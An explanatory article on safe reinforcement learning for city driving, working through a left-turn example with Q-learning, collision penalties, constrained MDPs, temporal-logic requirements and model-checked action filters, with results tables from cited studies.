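# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving in cities: methods and validation

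## The driving decision that reinforcement learning is asked to make

An autonomous vehicle repeats one cycle many times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings, software estimates where other road users are and where they may go, and a planner chooses what the vehicle does next. Reinforcement learning is one way to produce the planner without writing rules for when to go, yield or brake. Engineers let a program drive, usually in simulation, score the results with a numerical reward, and adjust the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The result is a policy, a function that maps the information available to the vehicle to an action. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Engineers call the vehicle it controls the ego vehicle.

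Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). But a policy that earns a high reward on average can still cause occasional crashes. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to prevent those crashes, or at least bound how often they happen.

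A left turn shows most of the difficulties. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019), from Stanford University and the Honda Research Institute, works through one in unusual detail. The ego vehicle waits at the end of a side road that meets a main street at a T-intersection with no signals or stop signs. Cars come from the left and the right, pedestrians may step onto any of three crosswalks, and a building can hide some of them. The vehicle follows a fixed path, so it does not have to decide how to steer. Every tenth of a second, it picks one of four accelerations: −4 m/s² (hard braking), −2 m/s² (moderate braking), 0 or +2 m/s².

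### The turn as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated decisions using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the left turn, the state lists the position, heading and speed of the ego vehicle and of every other car and pedestrian, plus the position and size of each obstacle. It also has a value, "absent", for a road user who has not appeared yet but might. The actions are the four accelerations.

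The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Bouton and colleagues model the ego vehicle's motion with simple mechanics and no randomness. The other cars follow a rule-based driver model with added random acceleration, which has a standard deviation of 2 m/s². New cars and pedestrians appear with a constant probability at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include speeds, because position alone doesn't show where a car is heading.

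The reward is 1 for reaching the far side of the turn and 0 otherwise. How large a penalty to give a collision is a separate design problem. The reward is the same however long the turn takes, but a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies it once for every step of delay, so faster turns are worth more. With an illustrative γ of 0.99, a turn that takes 5 seconds, or 50 steps, is worth about 0.61 at the start, and a turn that takes 10 seconds is worth about 0.37.

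The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the discounted reward expected from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. If the vehicle had the Q-values of the best possible policy, written Q*, driving would reduce to comparing four numbers and taking the action with the largest. Those values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[ R(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') \right]$$

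Here Pr(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, R is the reward, and V*(s′) is the largest Q*-value among the actions a′ available in s′. The value of accelerating now, for example, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over everything the other road users might do in the meantime.

Solving the equation directly requires the whole transition model. Q-learning gets by with samples. The program takes an action in the simulator, records the reward r and the next state, and nudges its estimate towards what it has just experienced:

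$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the ego vehicle is at the mouth of the side road, a car is 40 metres off to the left, and the current estimate for accelerating at +2 m/s² is 0.50. The simulator runs for a tenth of a second. The turn is unfinished, so r is 0, and the best of the four estimates in the new state is 0.60. The target is then 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594, which is 0.094 above the old estimate. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.094 = 0.5094. This correction is tiny, but the target on the step that completes the turn is exactly 1, and over many simulated turns that value spreads backwards, state by state, from the goal to the side road. During training the program also occasionally takes a random action. Otherwise, it would never correct its estimate for a good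 action that it currently rates poorly.

The update assumes a table with one entry for each state and action, and such a table gets out of hand quickly. With only the ego vehicle, one car and one pedestrian, on a coarse grid of 2 metres and 2 m/s, Bouton and colleagues counted about 23 million states. Every further road user multiplies that number. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network. Theirs takes twelve numbers (two coordinates, a heading and a speed for each of the three road users) and passes them through four layers of 32 nodes to estimate the Q-values. Training then changes the network's weights θ, rather than a table entry, so as to shrink the squared gap between target and estimate:

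$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

The network can estimate values for states that never came up in training. But correcting the value for one situation also shifts the estimates for others, which doesn't happen in a table, and no single value is certain to be right. To keep these shifts from destabilizing training, deep Q-learning trains on a random mix of stored experience and computes its targets with an older copy of the network that changes only slowly.

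No real vehicle knows the state, although the formulation above assumes it does. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the decision-maker receives only noisy or incomplete observations of the state. In the simulated left turn, position measurements are off by about half a metre, the sensors miss a visible road user one time in ten, and a car behind the building produces no observation. A belief is a probability distribution over possible states. For instance, the vehicle might assign a probability of 0.3 to a car being behind the building and revise that figure with each new observation.

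### Where the policy sits in the vehicle

The left-turn policy receives a list of road users from other software and returns an acceleration. This is the modular design, in which perception, prediction, planning and control are separate subsystems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that this design gives each module a clear technical objective and usually lets engineers trace a failure to one module, but that its main weakness is brittle connections between modules. A perception module tuned for its average detection score may score well and still miss the one distant cyclist on whom the decision to turn depends.

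End-to-end driving addresses this by training a single system to turn sensor data into a planned trajectory or controls. The British company Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task, and Tesla replaced its older modular code with an end-to-end design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded there that modular code had been much easier to debug, but said Tesla abandoned it because "codifying human values was really difficult".

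The contrast is less sharp than the labels suggest, because many systems called "end-to-end" contain explicit object lists, maps of occupied space or even safety filters. Guan and colleagues therefore apply the term to any system whose parts are trained together to improve the final driving behaviour. Waymo's design sits in between. Its components exchange learned numerical codes, and training signals flow through the entire model, but the model also outputs objects and road layout explicitly, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a pure end-to-end network, from pixels to steering, risks failures that nobody can explain. Waymo is not a neutral judge of its competitors' architecture, but a checker does need a pedestrian's position to reject a trajectory for passing too close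 to that pedestrian.

### Learning from reward or from human drivers

Most learned driving systems began with imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce what expert drivers did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a network learns from recorded examples to predict the human driver's action in each situation. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write that the method is simple and scales well to large datasets, but that its characteristic failure is covariate shift. The policy learns from states that human drivers got into, and on the road its own small errors carry it into other states, where its errors compound.

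In the left turn, this problem would appear halfway across. Recordings contain thousands of drivers who judged the gap correctly, but very few who were caught in the middle of the main street with a car arriving faster than expected. A reinforcement learner repeatedly gets into that position through its own mistakes, and the reward trains it to get out. Rahmani and colleagues list several drawbacks of this approach: it needs millions of simulated interactions, rewards that are too simple lead to unintended behaviour while more complex ones are hard to tune, and the simulator differs from the street.

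The choice of training signal is separate from the choice of architecture, since engineers can train an end-to-end network by imitation, by reward or by both. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation and reinforcement learning as the most prominent end-to-end approaches. Guan and colleagues find reinforcement learning less dominant in the research literature, and think it most useful as an addition to imitation, for interaction with other traffic and for recovery from the policy's own errors. Rahmani and colleagues describe an earlier Waymo system that combined the two in this way. It started from behaviour cloning on more than 100,000 miles of real driving, and adding reinforcement learning made it noticeably more robust in difficult scenarios.

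### Why city streets are harder than motorways

On a motorway, a vehicle mostly has to keep its lane and its distance, and it seldom meets pedestrians, cyclists or four-way intersections (Lee, 2025, *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*). Many self-driving projects started there for that reason. The T-intersection has almost all the difficulties that the motorway lacks. Its road users move in different ways, since a pedestrian, unlike a car, can stop or turn back within a step. They also respond to each other. A car on the main street slows for a pedestrian on the crosswalk, which may open a gap for the ego vehicle, and an oncoming driver who wants to turn left may give way once the ego vehicle has started to move. The decision to go therefore depends partly on how others will respond to it. Buildings and parked vehicles hide some of these road users.

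Some rules are only temporary. Waymo mentions sudden detours, temporary stop signs and a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. Bouton (2020), in *Safe and scalable planning under uncertainty for autonomous driving*, concluded that writing strategies by hand is unlikely to scale, because the designer must foresee each such situation and find a suitable behaviour for it.

City driving involves a greater variety of decisions than motorway driving, but a wrong decision on a motorway can have more severe consequences. Mykel Kochenderfer, one of the researchers behind the left-turn work, remarked in IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* that speed makes errors more serious. Waymo opened motorway rides to the public only in November 2025, long after it began carrying passengers on city streets. In eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*,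 its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called motorway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human backup.

### The hand-written rule that learning has to beat

The standard alternative at an intersection is a rule based on time to collision. The ego vehicle estimates how long each approaching car needs to reach the crossing point and goes only if every estimate exceeds a threshold. A car 40 metres away at 10 m/s arrives in 4 seconds, so with a threshold of 5 seconds the ego vehicle waits. The rule is easy to understand, and an engineer can make it safer by raising the threshold.

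The threshold rule does well in simple scenes. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) compared it with deep Q-networks over 10,000 simulated runs per scenario. They set the rule's threshold to the lowest value that produced no collisions and capped each run at 20 seconds. The better of their two networks decided only when to stop waiting and go.

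| Scenario | Measure | Time-to-collision rule | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | Runs completed | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| | Collisions | 0% | 0.01% |
| | Average time | 6.97 s | 5.24 s |
| Crowded six-lane crossing | Runs completed | 39.2% | 98.46% |
| | Collisions | 0% | 0.84% |
| | Average time | 12.55 s | 7.94 s |

In the left turn, the rule adds less than two seconds. At the crowded crossing, it never crashed, but it got across within the time limit in 39.2% of runs. A longer limit would have let some of the other runs finish, so the success rate partly reflects the limit used in the experiment.

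The rule causes delay because it requires a sufficient gap in every lane at once. If each lane were clear 60% of the time, independently of the rest, two lanes would be clear together 36% of the time and six lanes less than 5%. The usual version of the rule also assumes that cars hold their speed, so it makes no allowance for a driver who is about to yield. This assumption can also make the rule unsafe. Isele and colleagues mention a crash between two autonomous cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 robot race, for which one stated cause was a failure to anticipate the other vehicle's intent. Bouton and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that every approaching car accelerates as hard as it can, which makes the rule safer but lengthens the wait. In their busiest scenario, with a steady flow of cars and pedestrians, the reinforcement learning policies crossed about twice as fast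 as the rule.

Whether the rule avoids collisions also depends on the conditions. The cautious 2019 version is collision-free only if the vehicle observes everything perfectly, and it collided when the simulator added sensor noise. In the companion study, *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019), a similar hand-written rule had perfect observations but still crashed in 2.18% of runs with one other car and in 3.62% with a car and a pedestrian. This was probably because the other road users varied their speed at random and new ones could appear abruptly. With both a car and a pedestrian, an ordinary reinforcement learning policy crashed in 0.96% of runs and needed 22 time steps on average, compared with 42 for the rule.

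One collision in roughly every hundred turns is far too many for any street. Isele and colleagues varied the rule's threshold to trade speed against collisions, and their network gave a better combination of the two than the rule did in every scenario. But the network seldom reached zero collisions, and it had no setting equivalent to the rule's threshold, which an engineer can raise until the collisions stop.

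## Turning "drive safely" into a requirement a learner can satisfy

The obvious way to build a safety requirement into a learned policy is to subtract reward for every collision and increase the penalty until the crashes stop. Two alternatives take safety out of the reward. One limits the average cost assigned to unsafe events, and the other sets a minimum probability of finishing the manoeuvre without a crash. The three approaches permit quite different driving, even when their numerical values look similar.

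### Putting a price on collisions

Bouton and colleagues tested the penalty on the left turn. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, between −1 and −5 for a collision, and as low as −0.05 for each action, to discourage delay. A collision penalty of −1.5 gave the safest policy that was still usable, meaning no slower than choosing at random among safe actions. With a penalty of −5, the car stayed at its starting position.

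The crash penalty determines how much slower a policy can be and still score higher by avoiding crashes. Two policies from the study show how large the penalty has to be. The ordinary learned policy takes 22 steps but crashes in about 1% of turns. A careful policy, which could choose only from actions that a separate filter allowed, took 28 steps and had no crashes in 10,000 turns. With the discount factor again at 0.99, the fast policy scores about 0.794 minus 1% of the penalty, and the careful one scores 0.755. The careful policy therefore scores higher only if the penalty exceeds about 3.9. With a penalty of 1.5, a learner that maximized its reward perfectly would choose the fast policy.

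The car probably stays parked because of the training process, not because parking earns more. Even at −5, the fast policy earns about 0.74, compared with 0 for never moving. But an untrained policy crashes often, and if more than about one attempt in seven ends in a collision, driving off earns less on average than standing still. A learner that settles on standing still then stops collecting the experience it needs to learn to cross. So the penalty that makes careful driving worthwhile may also be large enough to stop the car from learning to drive.

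A more general objection comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Suppose that a run without an accident earns something between −1 and 1, and that an accident, which has probability p, earns −M. Accidents lower the average reward by pM. If pM is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more manoeuvres can score higher than a careful one, so M must be much larger than 1/p. But the variance of the reward then grows roughly as

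$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \approx pM^2$$

which is larger still. Their target for p is one in a billion. With M at ten billion, accidents lower the average reward by 10, while the standard deviation from run to run is about 316,000.

A milder case shows how this affects training. Let p be 1 in 10,000 and M be 100,000, so that accidents again lower the average reward by 10. The program estimates its policy's average reward from batches of 1,000 runs. About nine batches in ten contain no accident, and their average lies between −1 and 1, as if the policy were harmless. Most of the others contain one accident, and their average is about −100, roughly ten times worse than the true value. The program therefore adjusts the policy after every batch using an estimate that is far from the true average.

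A standard way to reduce such noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward, from every result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline is just as hard to estimate. They also note that a learner needs 1/p runs on average to see one accident of probability p. They limit learning to choices such as the target speed and whom to give way to, and leave safety to a trajectory planner with fixed constraints.

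The 1/p figure assumes that accidents occur in training at their natural rate. It helps to start simulator runs a second before a conflict and to penalize near misses in the reward, since they are far more common than crashes. But near misses are only a proxy for crashes, and the engineer still has to guess how heavily to penalize one relative to a crash.

### Setting a limit on average cost

A constrained MDP keeps two accounts. Each step has a cost C as well as a reward R, and the policy must collect as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays within a limit d:

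$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, the expected cost is the probability of a collision, ignoring discounting. A limit of 0.001 allows one crash in a thousand turns, which is much easier to discuss than a penalty of −3.9.

The usual solution is the Lagrangian method, which *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) calls the most common algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning. Write J_R for the expected reward in the formula and J_C for the expected cost. The method introduces a multiplier λ, which is never negative, and trains the policy to maximize

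$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

For any fixed λ, this is just a reward with a collision penalty. What the method adds is an automatic adjustment of the penalty after each batch of runs, with a step size α:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings for one such system. A collision with a given road user has a cost of 50, the limit on the average cost is 0.1, λ starts at 0.001 and α is 0.035. Suppose the car hits a cyclist in 20% of the runs in the first batch. The average cost is then 10, which is 9.9 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.001 + 0.035 × 9.9 = 0.3475. In the next round of training, hitting a cyclist lowers the reward by 0.3475 × 50, or about 17. If the collision rate then drops to 10%, the average cost is 5, λ rises to about 0.52, and the penalty for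 a collision rises to about 26. λ keeps rising until the average cost falls to 0.1, which is one collision in 500 runs.

Lian and colleagues tested this at an intersection in CARLA, a driving simulator. They made the traffic deliberately hostile: a cyclist who may run the red light, a car one metre behind the ego vehicle and another car alongside. Their baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy network directly instead of learning Q-values. With a collision penalty in its reward, PPO crashed in 44% of test runs. The Lagrangian version crashed in 23%, and their refinement of it in 9%.

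A limit of 0.1 for each of three road users permits collisions in at most 0.6% of runs. The limit helped, but even the best policy far exceeded it. One likely reason is that the published training schedule, 4 million steps in batches of 200,000, allows only 20 updates of λ. Including a limit in a constrained MDP does not guarantee that the trained policy will meet it.

In ordinary traffic, the gain can be hard to detect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, compared another standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, with its Lagrangian version on a left turn without signals. Both crashed in 1% of runs in lighter traffic. In denser traffic, the rates were 8% and 5%, with standard deviations of 7 and 6 percentage points, so the difference could be chance. Hu and colleagues say that methods of this kind often fail to reach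 zero violations because the cost signal fades as violations become rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found much the same problem with penalties, and a self-adjusting penalty doesn't avoid it.

A policy that meets an average limit may still be unacceptable. Suppose the limit is one collision per 1,000 turns. In 990 of those turns the view is clear and the policy never crashes. In the other 10, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the policy hits one in ten of these pedestrians. That comes to one collision per 1,000 turns, so the policy complies. Slowing down for parked vans would reduce its reward, and the constraint does not require it. If the engineers add another 1,000 easy turns to the simulator, the policy can hit one in five of these pedestrians and still comply.

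One remedy is to vary the penalty for risk with the situation. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes Feasible Actor Critic, which replaces the single penalty weight λ with a function of the state, λ(s), so the penalty can be higher beside a van than on an open road. Another remedy is to use a tail-risk objective, which weighs the worst outcomes instead of the mean.

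Another remedy is to set a separate limit for each road user, as Lian and colleagues do, but these limits can conflict. When a cyclist cuts in and a car follows one metre behind, braking protects the cyclist but increases the risk that the car behind will hit the ego vehicle. They found that some pairs of training signals in the Lagrangian version of PPO pointed in opposite directions and partly cancelled each other. Their refinement weights each cost by the estimated probability that it is the critical one at that moment, and gives the cyclist a higher starting weight than either car.

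### Forecasting the next violation

The policy receives a collision cost only after the crash, when it is too late to avoid it. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested whether a forecast of such failures would help. After each training run, their program labels the states before every collision or departure from the road with the number of steps that remained. A small network learns to predict this number as a set of probabilities, up to 60 steps ahead, and the policy receives the prediction as an extra input.

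They used scenarios from two collections of recorded traffic, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the Boston part of nuPlan, with 5,000 from each for training and another 1,000 for testing. A simulator replayed the scenarios with other vehicles that react to the ego vehicle. Each step in a collision or off the road added 2 to the cost. They trained five constrained algorithms, which differ in how they enforce the cost limit, with and without the forecast. A run counted as a success if the ego vehicle reached its destination.

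| Algorithm | Waymo: success, without → with | Waymo: average cost | nuPlan: success, without → with | nuPlan: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 88% → 82% | 2.00 → 1.52 | 79% → 78% | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 90% | 2.03 → 1.54 | 72% → 66% | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 67% → 92% | 1.15 → 1.22 | 52% → 71% | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 82% → 83% | 2.61 → 1.60 | 92% → 74% | 1.56 → 3.52 |
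| P3O | 89% → 93% | 1.96 → 1.25 | 78% → 85% | 3.24 → 2.75 |

The forecast mostly helped on the Waymo scenes, but the results on nuPlan were mixed. Only P3O improved both success and cost on both datasets. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report effect sizes (r) of 0.65 to 0.86 for the significant gains in success and 0.70 to 0.83 for the reductions in cost, where 0.5 counts as large.

The percentages in the table are probably a better guide than these effect sizes to how much the forecast helped. For PPO-Lagrangian on the Waymo scenes, r is 0.85 for a rise from 81% to 90%. But if each scenario is either a success or a failure, the paper's formula gives an r of at most about 0.3 for a 9-point gain over 1,000 pairs. The calculation probably left out the scenarios in which both versions had the same result, in which case r measures how one-sided the differences were.

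The average costs also need careful interpretation. PPO-Lagrangian with the forecast had an average cost of 1.54 on the Waymo scenes, with a standard deviation of 7.13. Since costs can't be negative, a spread that wide suggests that most scenarios had little or no cost and a few had very high costs, as in the example of the parked van.

A policy can also lower its cost by driving less. When PPO-Lagrangian policies trained on nuPlan drove the Waymo scenes, the forecast cut average cost from 3.49 to 1.45 but also cut average route completion from 73% to 37%. Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend combining PPO-Lagrangian with the forecast for safety-critical use because cost fell in every comparison, but that advice looks doubtful if the car covers only half as much of its route.

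### "No collision until the goal"

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Bouton and colleagues wrote their safety requirement for the left turn as

$$\Pr\big(\neg\,\text{collision}\;\,\mathsf{U}\;\,\text{goal}\big) > 0.9999$$

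In words, the probability that the ego vehicle reaches a point 20 metres from the intersection without hitting anyone first must be above 0.9999. "Until" in this logic means that the goal must eventually be reached, so a car that never leaves the side road fails the requirement. That car would satisfy the simpler formula G ¬collision ("there is never a collision"), provided nobody drove into it.

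Bouton and colleagues compute this probability separately for every state and action, assuming the vehicle drives as safely as possible afterwards. An action beside the parked van must therefore meet the 0.9999 threshold on its own, whereas an average limit would let easy turns elsewhere offset its risk. How to enforce the threshold, and what to do when no action meets it, are separate problems.

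The probability also depends on the traffic model used to calculate it, and simulation is a weak check on a probability this high. The filtered policy had no collisions in 10,000 runs, but a policy that crashed on average once in 10,000 turns would have a 37% chance of the same result.

A threshold of 0.9999 allows a taxi that makes 20 such turns a day to fail once every 500 days on average, which amounts to two failures a day across a fleet of 1,000 taxis. If one failure per taxi in ten years were tolerable, the threshold would have to be about 0.999986. The formula also counts a scraped bumper and a dead pedestrian as the same event, so a sensible specification would set a separate, higher threshold for avoiding collisions with people.

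Bouton and colleagues describe the threshold as an acceptable level of risk and note that temporal logic can express specifications from regulators and policymakers. In *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Leurent (2020) leaves the choice of risk level to the system's designer. He trains a range of policies from cautious to aggressive and provides a slider for adjusting the accepted risk in real time. Accepting some risk is meant to avoid the "freezing robot problem," in which a vehicle that always assumes the worst about other drivers has trouble merging or crossing at all.

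The company shouldn't set the limit alone, because it gains from shorter waits while people outside the car bear much of the risk. Its designers are well placed to say how much delay each setting adds, but a public authority should set the limit, preferably per mile or per hour of driving so that people can compare it with human drivers. Engineers can then convert it into thresholds for particular manoeuvres, as in the taxi example.

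### Choosing a statement, and what all three leave out

An engineer can combine these methods. Bouton and colleagues put collision avoidance in the formula and used the reward only for speed, and in training their restricted policy earned as much reward as the unrestricted one. For collisions, a probability threshold is the best choice when the traffic model is credible and the scene is small enough to compute. If only a simulator is available, or there are too many road users, a cost limit is the practical substitute, preferably with separate limits for the most dangerous situations and a check that the trained policy meets them. Penalties in the reward suit matters of degree, such as comfort and delay.

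None of this covers traffic law unless someone writes it in. Hu and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to both a collision and running a red light. If both count toward the same limit, a policy could reach that limit through collisions alone or red lights alone. Temporal logic handles such rules better. For example, "do not enter until stopped" represents a stop sign reasonably well. But the law sometimes permits what it normally forbids, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light, and the formula needs an exception for every such case.

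Courtesy is harder to write as a formula. A car that pulls out and forces a driver on the main street to brake hard still satisfies "no collision until the goal". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used the reward to encourage their policy to merge without disrupting other vehicles. The reward is a reasonable place for this goal because small impositions on other drivers are a normal part of city driving.

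The formula also has no deadline, so a car that blocks the side road for ten minutes before turning complies with it. An engineer could add a time limit, but in heavy traffic the car might have to take more risk to meet it. Lian and colleagues discourage blocking through the reward, subtracting 0.5 for every step below a minimum speed and 100 for a collision. Their simulator runs at 20 steps a second. If the policy acts at every step, a car that stands still for ten seconds loses as much reward, before discounting, as it would for a collision.

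## Restricting the policy to actions judged safe

Bouton and colleagues require a probability above 0.9999 that the vehicle completes its left turn without a collision. To enforce this, they place an action filter between the policy and the vehicle. The filter removes every action that fails a safety test, and the policy chooses among the rest. Researchers also call this kind of filter a shield, a mask or a safety layer. Other designs let the policy choose first and then replace the action if it is unsafe.

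### Computing which actions are safe enough

The filter uses model checking, a family of methods from software verification that calculate whether a model of a system meets a formal requirement, or the probability that it does. Bouton and colleagues run this calculation before learning starts. They divide positions into steps of 2 metres and speeds into steps of 2 m/s (1 m/s for pedestrians), which gives 204 possible states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian.

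For each state s and action a, the program computes P(s, a), the highest probability of finishing the turn safely that any policy could achieve after that action. It does so by value iteration, which sweeps over the whole grid again and again. P starts at 1 in the goal states and at 0 everywhere else, and sweep k + 1 replaces the values from sweep k:

$$P^{(k+1)}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} P^{(k)}(s',a')$$

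This is the Bellman equation without the reward and the discount factor. A collision ends the run, so P stays at 0 in collision states. The sweeps stop when the values no longer change.

The filter then permits the actions whose probability exceeds the safety threshold λ:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\,a : P(s,a) > \lambda\,\}$$

The learner takes the action with the highest Q-value in this set, or occasionally a random one from the set during training. If the set is empty, the vehicle takes the action with the highest P. A real car is seldom exactly on a grid point, so the program averages the values at the surrounding points. Halfway between points with values of 1 and 0.9998, for example, it uses 0.9999. Bouton and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold to compensate for the error from averaging.

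A made-up example with two states shows the calculation. The ego vehicle waits on the side road, and the main street either has a gap in traffic or doesn't. Going succeeds with probability 0.99995 if there is a gap and 0.9 if there isn't. Waiting leads to each state with probability 0.5.

The first sweep gives the two values for going and leaves the value of waiting at 0. In the second sweep, the value of waiting becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99995 = 0.949975. In the third it rises to about 0.975, because waiting is now better than going when there is no gap. Each further sweep halves the remaining distance to its limit, 0.99995.

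| State | Action | Best probability of a safe finish | At a threshold of 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | Go | 0.9 | Blocked |
| No gap | Wait | 0.99995 | Permitted |
| Gap | Go | 0.99995 | Permitted |
| Gap | Wait | 0.99995 | Permitted |

The car has to wait if there is no gap. If there is one, both going and waiting are allowed, and the learned policy is to go because the discount factor makes a later finish worth less. If the threshold were 0.99999, no action would qualify in either state. The car would then fall back on the safest action, and going and waiting are equally safe when there is a gap.

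Waiting passes the threshold only at the twelfth sweep, so stopping the calculation early would make this filter too strict, which is the safer kind of error. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) warns of the opposite error in programs that compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Those programs start from zero risk, so stopping early makes them underestimate the risk.

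### What the filter did in simulation

Bouton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated turns for each policy in each of three scenes. Each cell gives the share of runs with a collision and the average number of time steps to the goal.

| Policy | One pedestrian | One car | A car and a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 0.05%, 41.8 steps | 2.18%, 26.6 steps | 3.62%, 42.1 steps |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.63%, 22.7 steps | 0.20%, 14.8 steps | 0.96%, 22.2 steps |
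| Filtered reinforcement learning | 0.00%, 17.2 steps | 0.00%, 22.4 steps | 0.00%, 28.5 steps |
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0.00%, 77.1 steps | 0.00%, 76.3 steps | 0.00%, 87.3 steps |

In the last row, a policy that picked permitted actions at random never crashed, though it took roughly three to four and a half times as long as the trained one. The safety in these runs therefore came from the filter, not from what the network had learned, which also explains why the filtered learner had no collisions during training.

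The delay varied between scenarios. With one car, the filtered policy needed about 50% more steps than the plain policy. With one pedestrian, it was faster, probably because the plain policy learned caution from a collision penalty and became more cautious than necessary.

The threshold of 0.9999 was never calculated for a car and a pedestrian together, which weakens the result for that scene. Bouton and colleagues solved the problem once with only a car and once with only a pedestrian, and permitted the actions that passed both tests. When no action passed both, the vehicle braked hard. Splitting the problem cuts about 23 million states to roughly 190,000, but passing both tests doesn't guarantee that an action is safe when both road users are present. The safe continuation after an action might be to stop for the pedestrian, which might leave the vehicle in the path of the car. In the later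 study on scene decomposition, they solved the problem with both road users in one model.

### Does the guarantee pass to the learner?

The model checker's calculation shows that after any permitted action, some policy would finish the turn safely with a probability above 0.9999. The learner need not follow that policy, so this result is weaker than Bouton and colleagues' claim that choosing only among permitted actions transfers the model checker's guarantee to the learner.

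A policy that always waits passes the test at every step of the two-state example. Each wait scores 0.99995 on the assumption that the car will go when a gap comes, but this car never goes, so its probability of reaching the goal is 0. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) describes the same problem in filters built with UPPAAL, a widely used model checker. A filter that permits every safe action also permits a car at a left turn to wait until nearly the end of the allotted time. In practice, a reward for finishing sooner prevents this.

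Repeated small risks are a more serious problem. Suppose that the car can edge forward to see better, that each such move has a chance of just under 0.0001 of causing a collision, and that the car could otherwise always complete the turn without further risk. The filter permits the move. At the next step it permits the move again, because the test takes no account of risks already taken. If the car does this for 100 steps, the probability of no collision is

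$$0.9999^{100} \approx 0.990$$

That is one crash in about 100 turns, while the requirement allows one in 10,000. This figure is a calculated worst case, but training that rewards speed will push the policy towards the riskier permitted actions whenever they are faster.

In simulation, the trained policy crashed far less often than in this worst case. It had no crashes in 10,000 runs, whereas taking the full risk of 0.0001 at each of the 28 steps in a run would have led to about 28. But 10,000 runs are too few to confirm the requirement, since the true crash rate could still be as high as about 0.0003 at the usual 95% confidence level.

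These probabilities also depend on the traffic model. In the filter's model, pedestrians walk at 0, 1 or 2 m/s, cars enter the scene at no more than 8 m/s (29 km/h), and the ego vehicle always knows whether an approaching car will turn. The model therefore assigns zero probability to a jogger moving at 3 m/s. The simulator used for the test runs relied on much the same assumptions, so the tests could not reveal errors in those assumptions.

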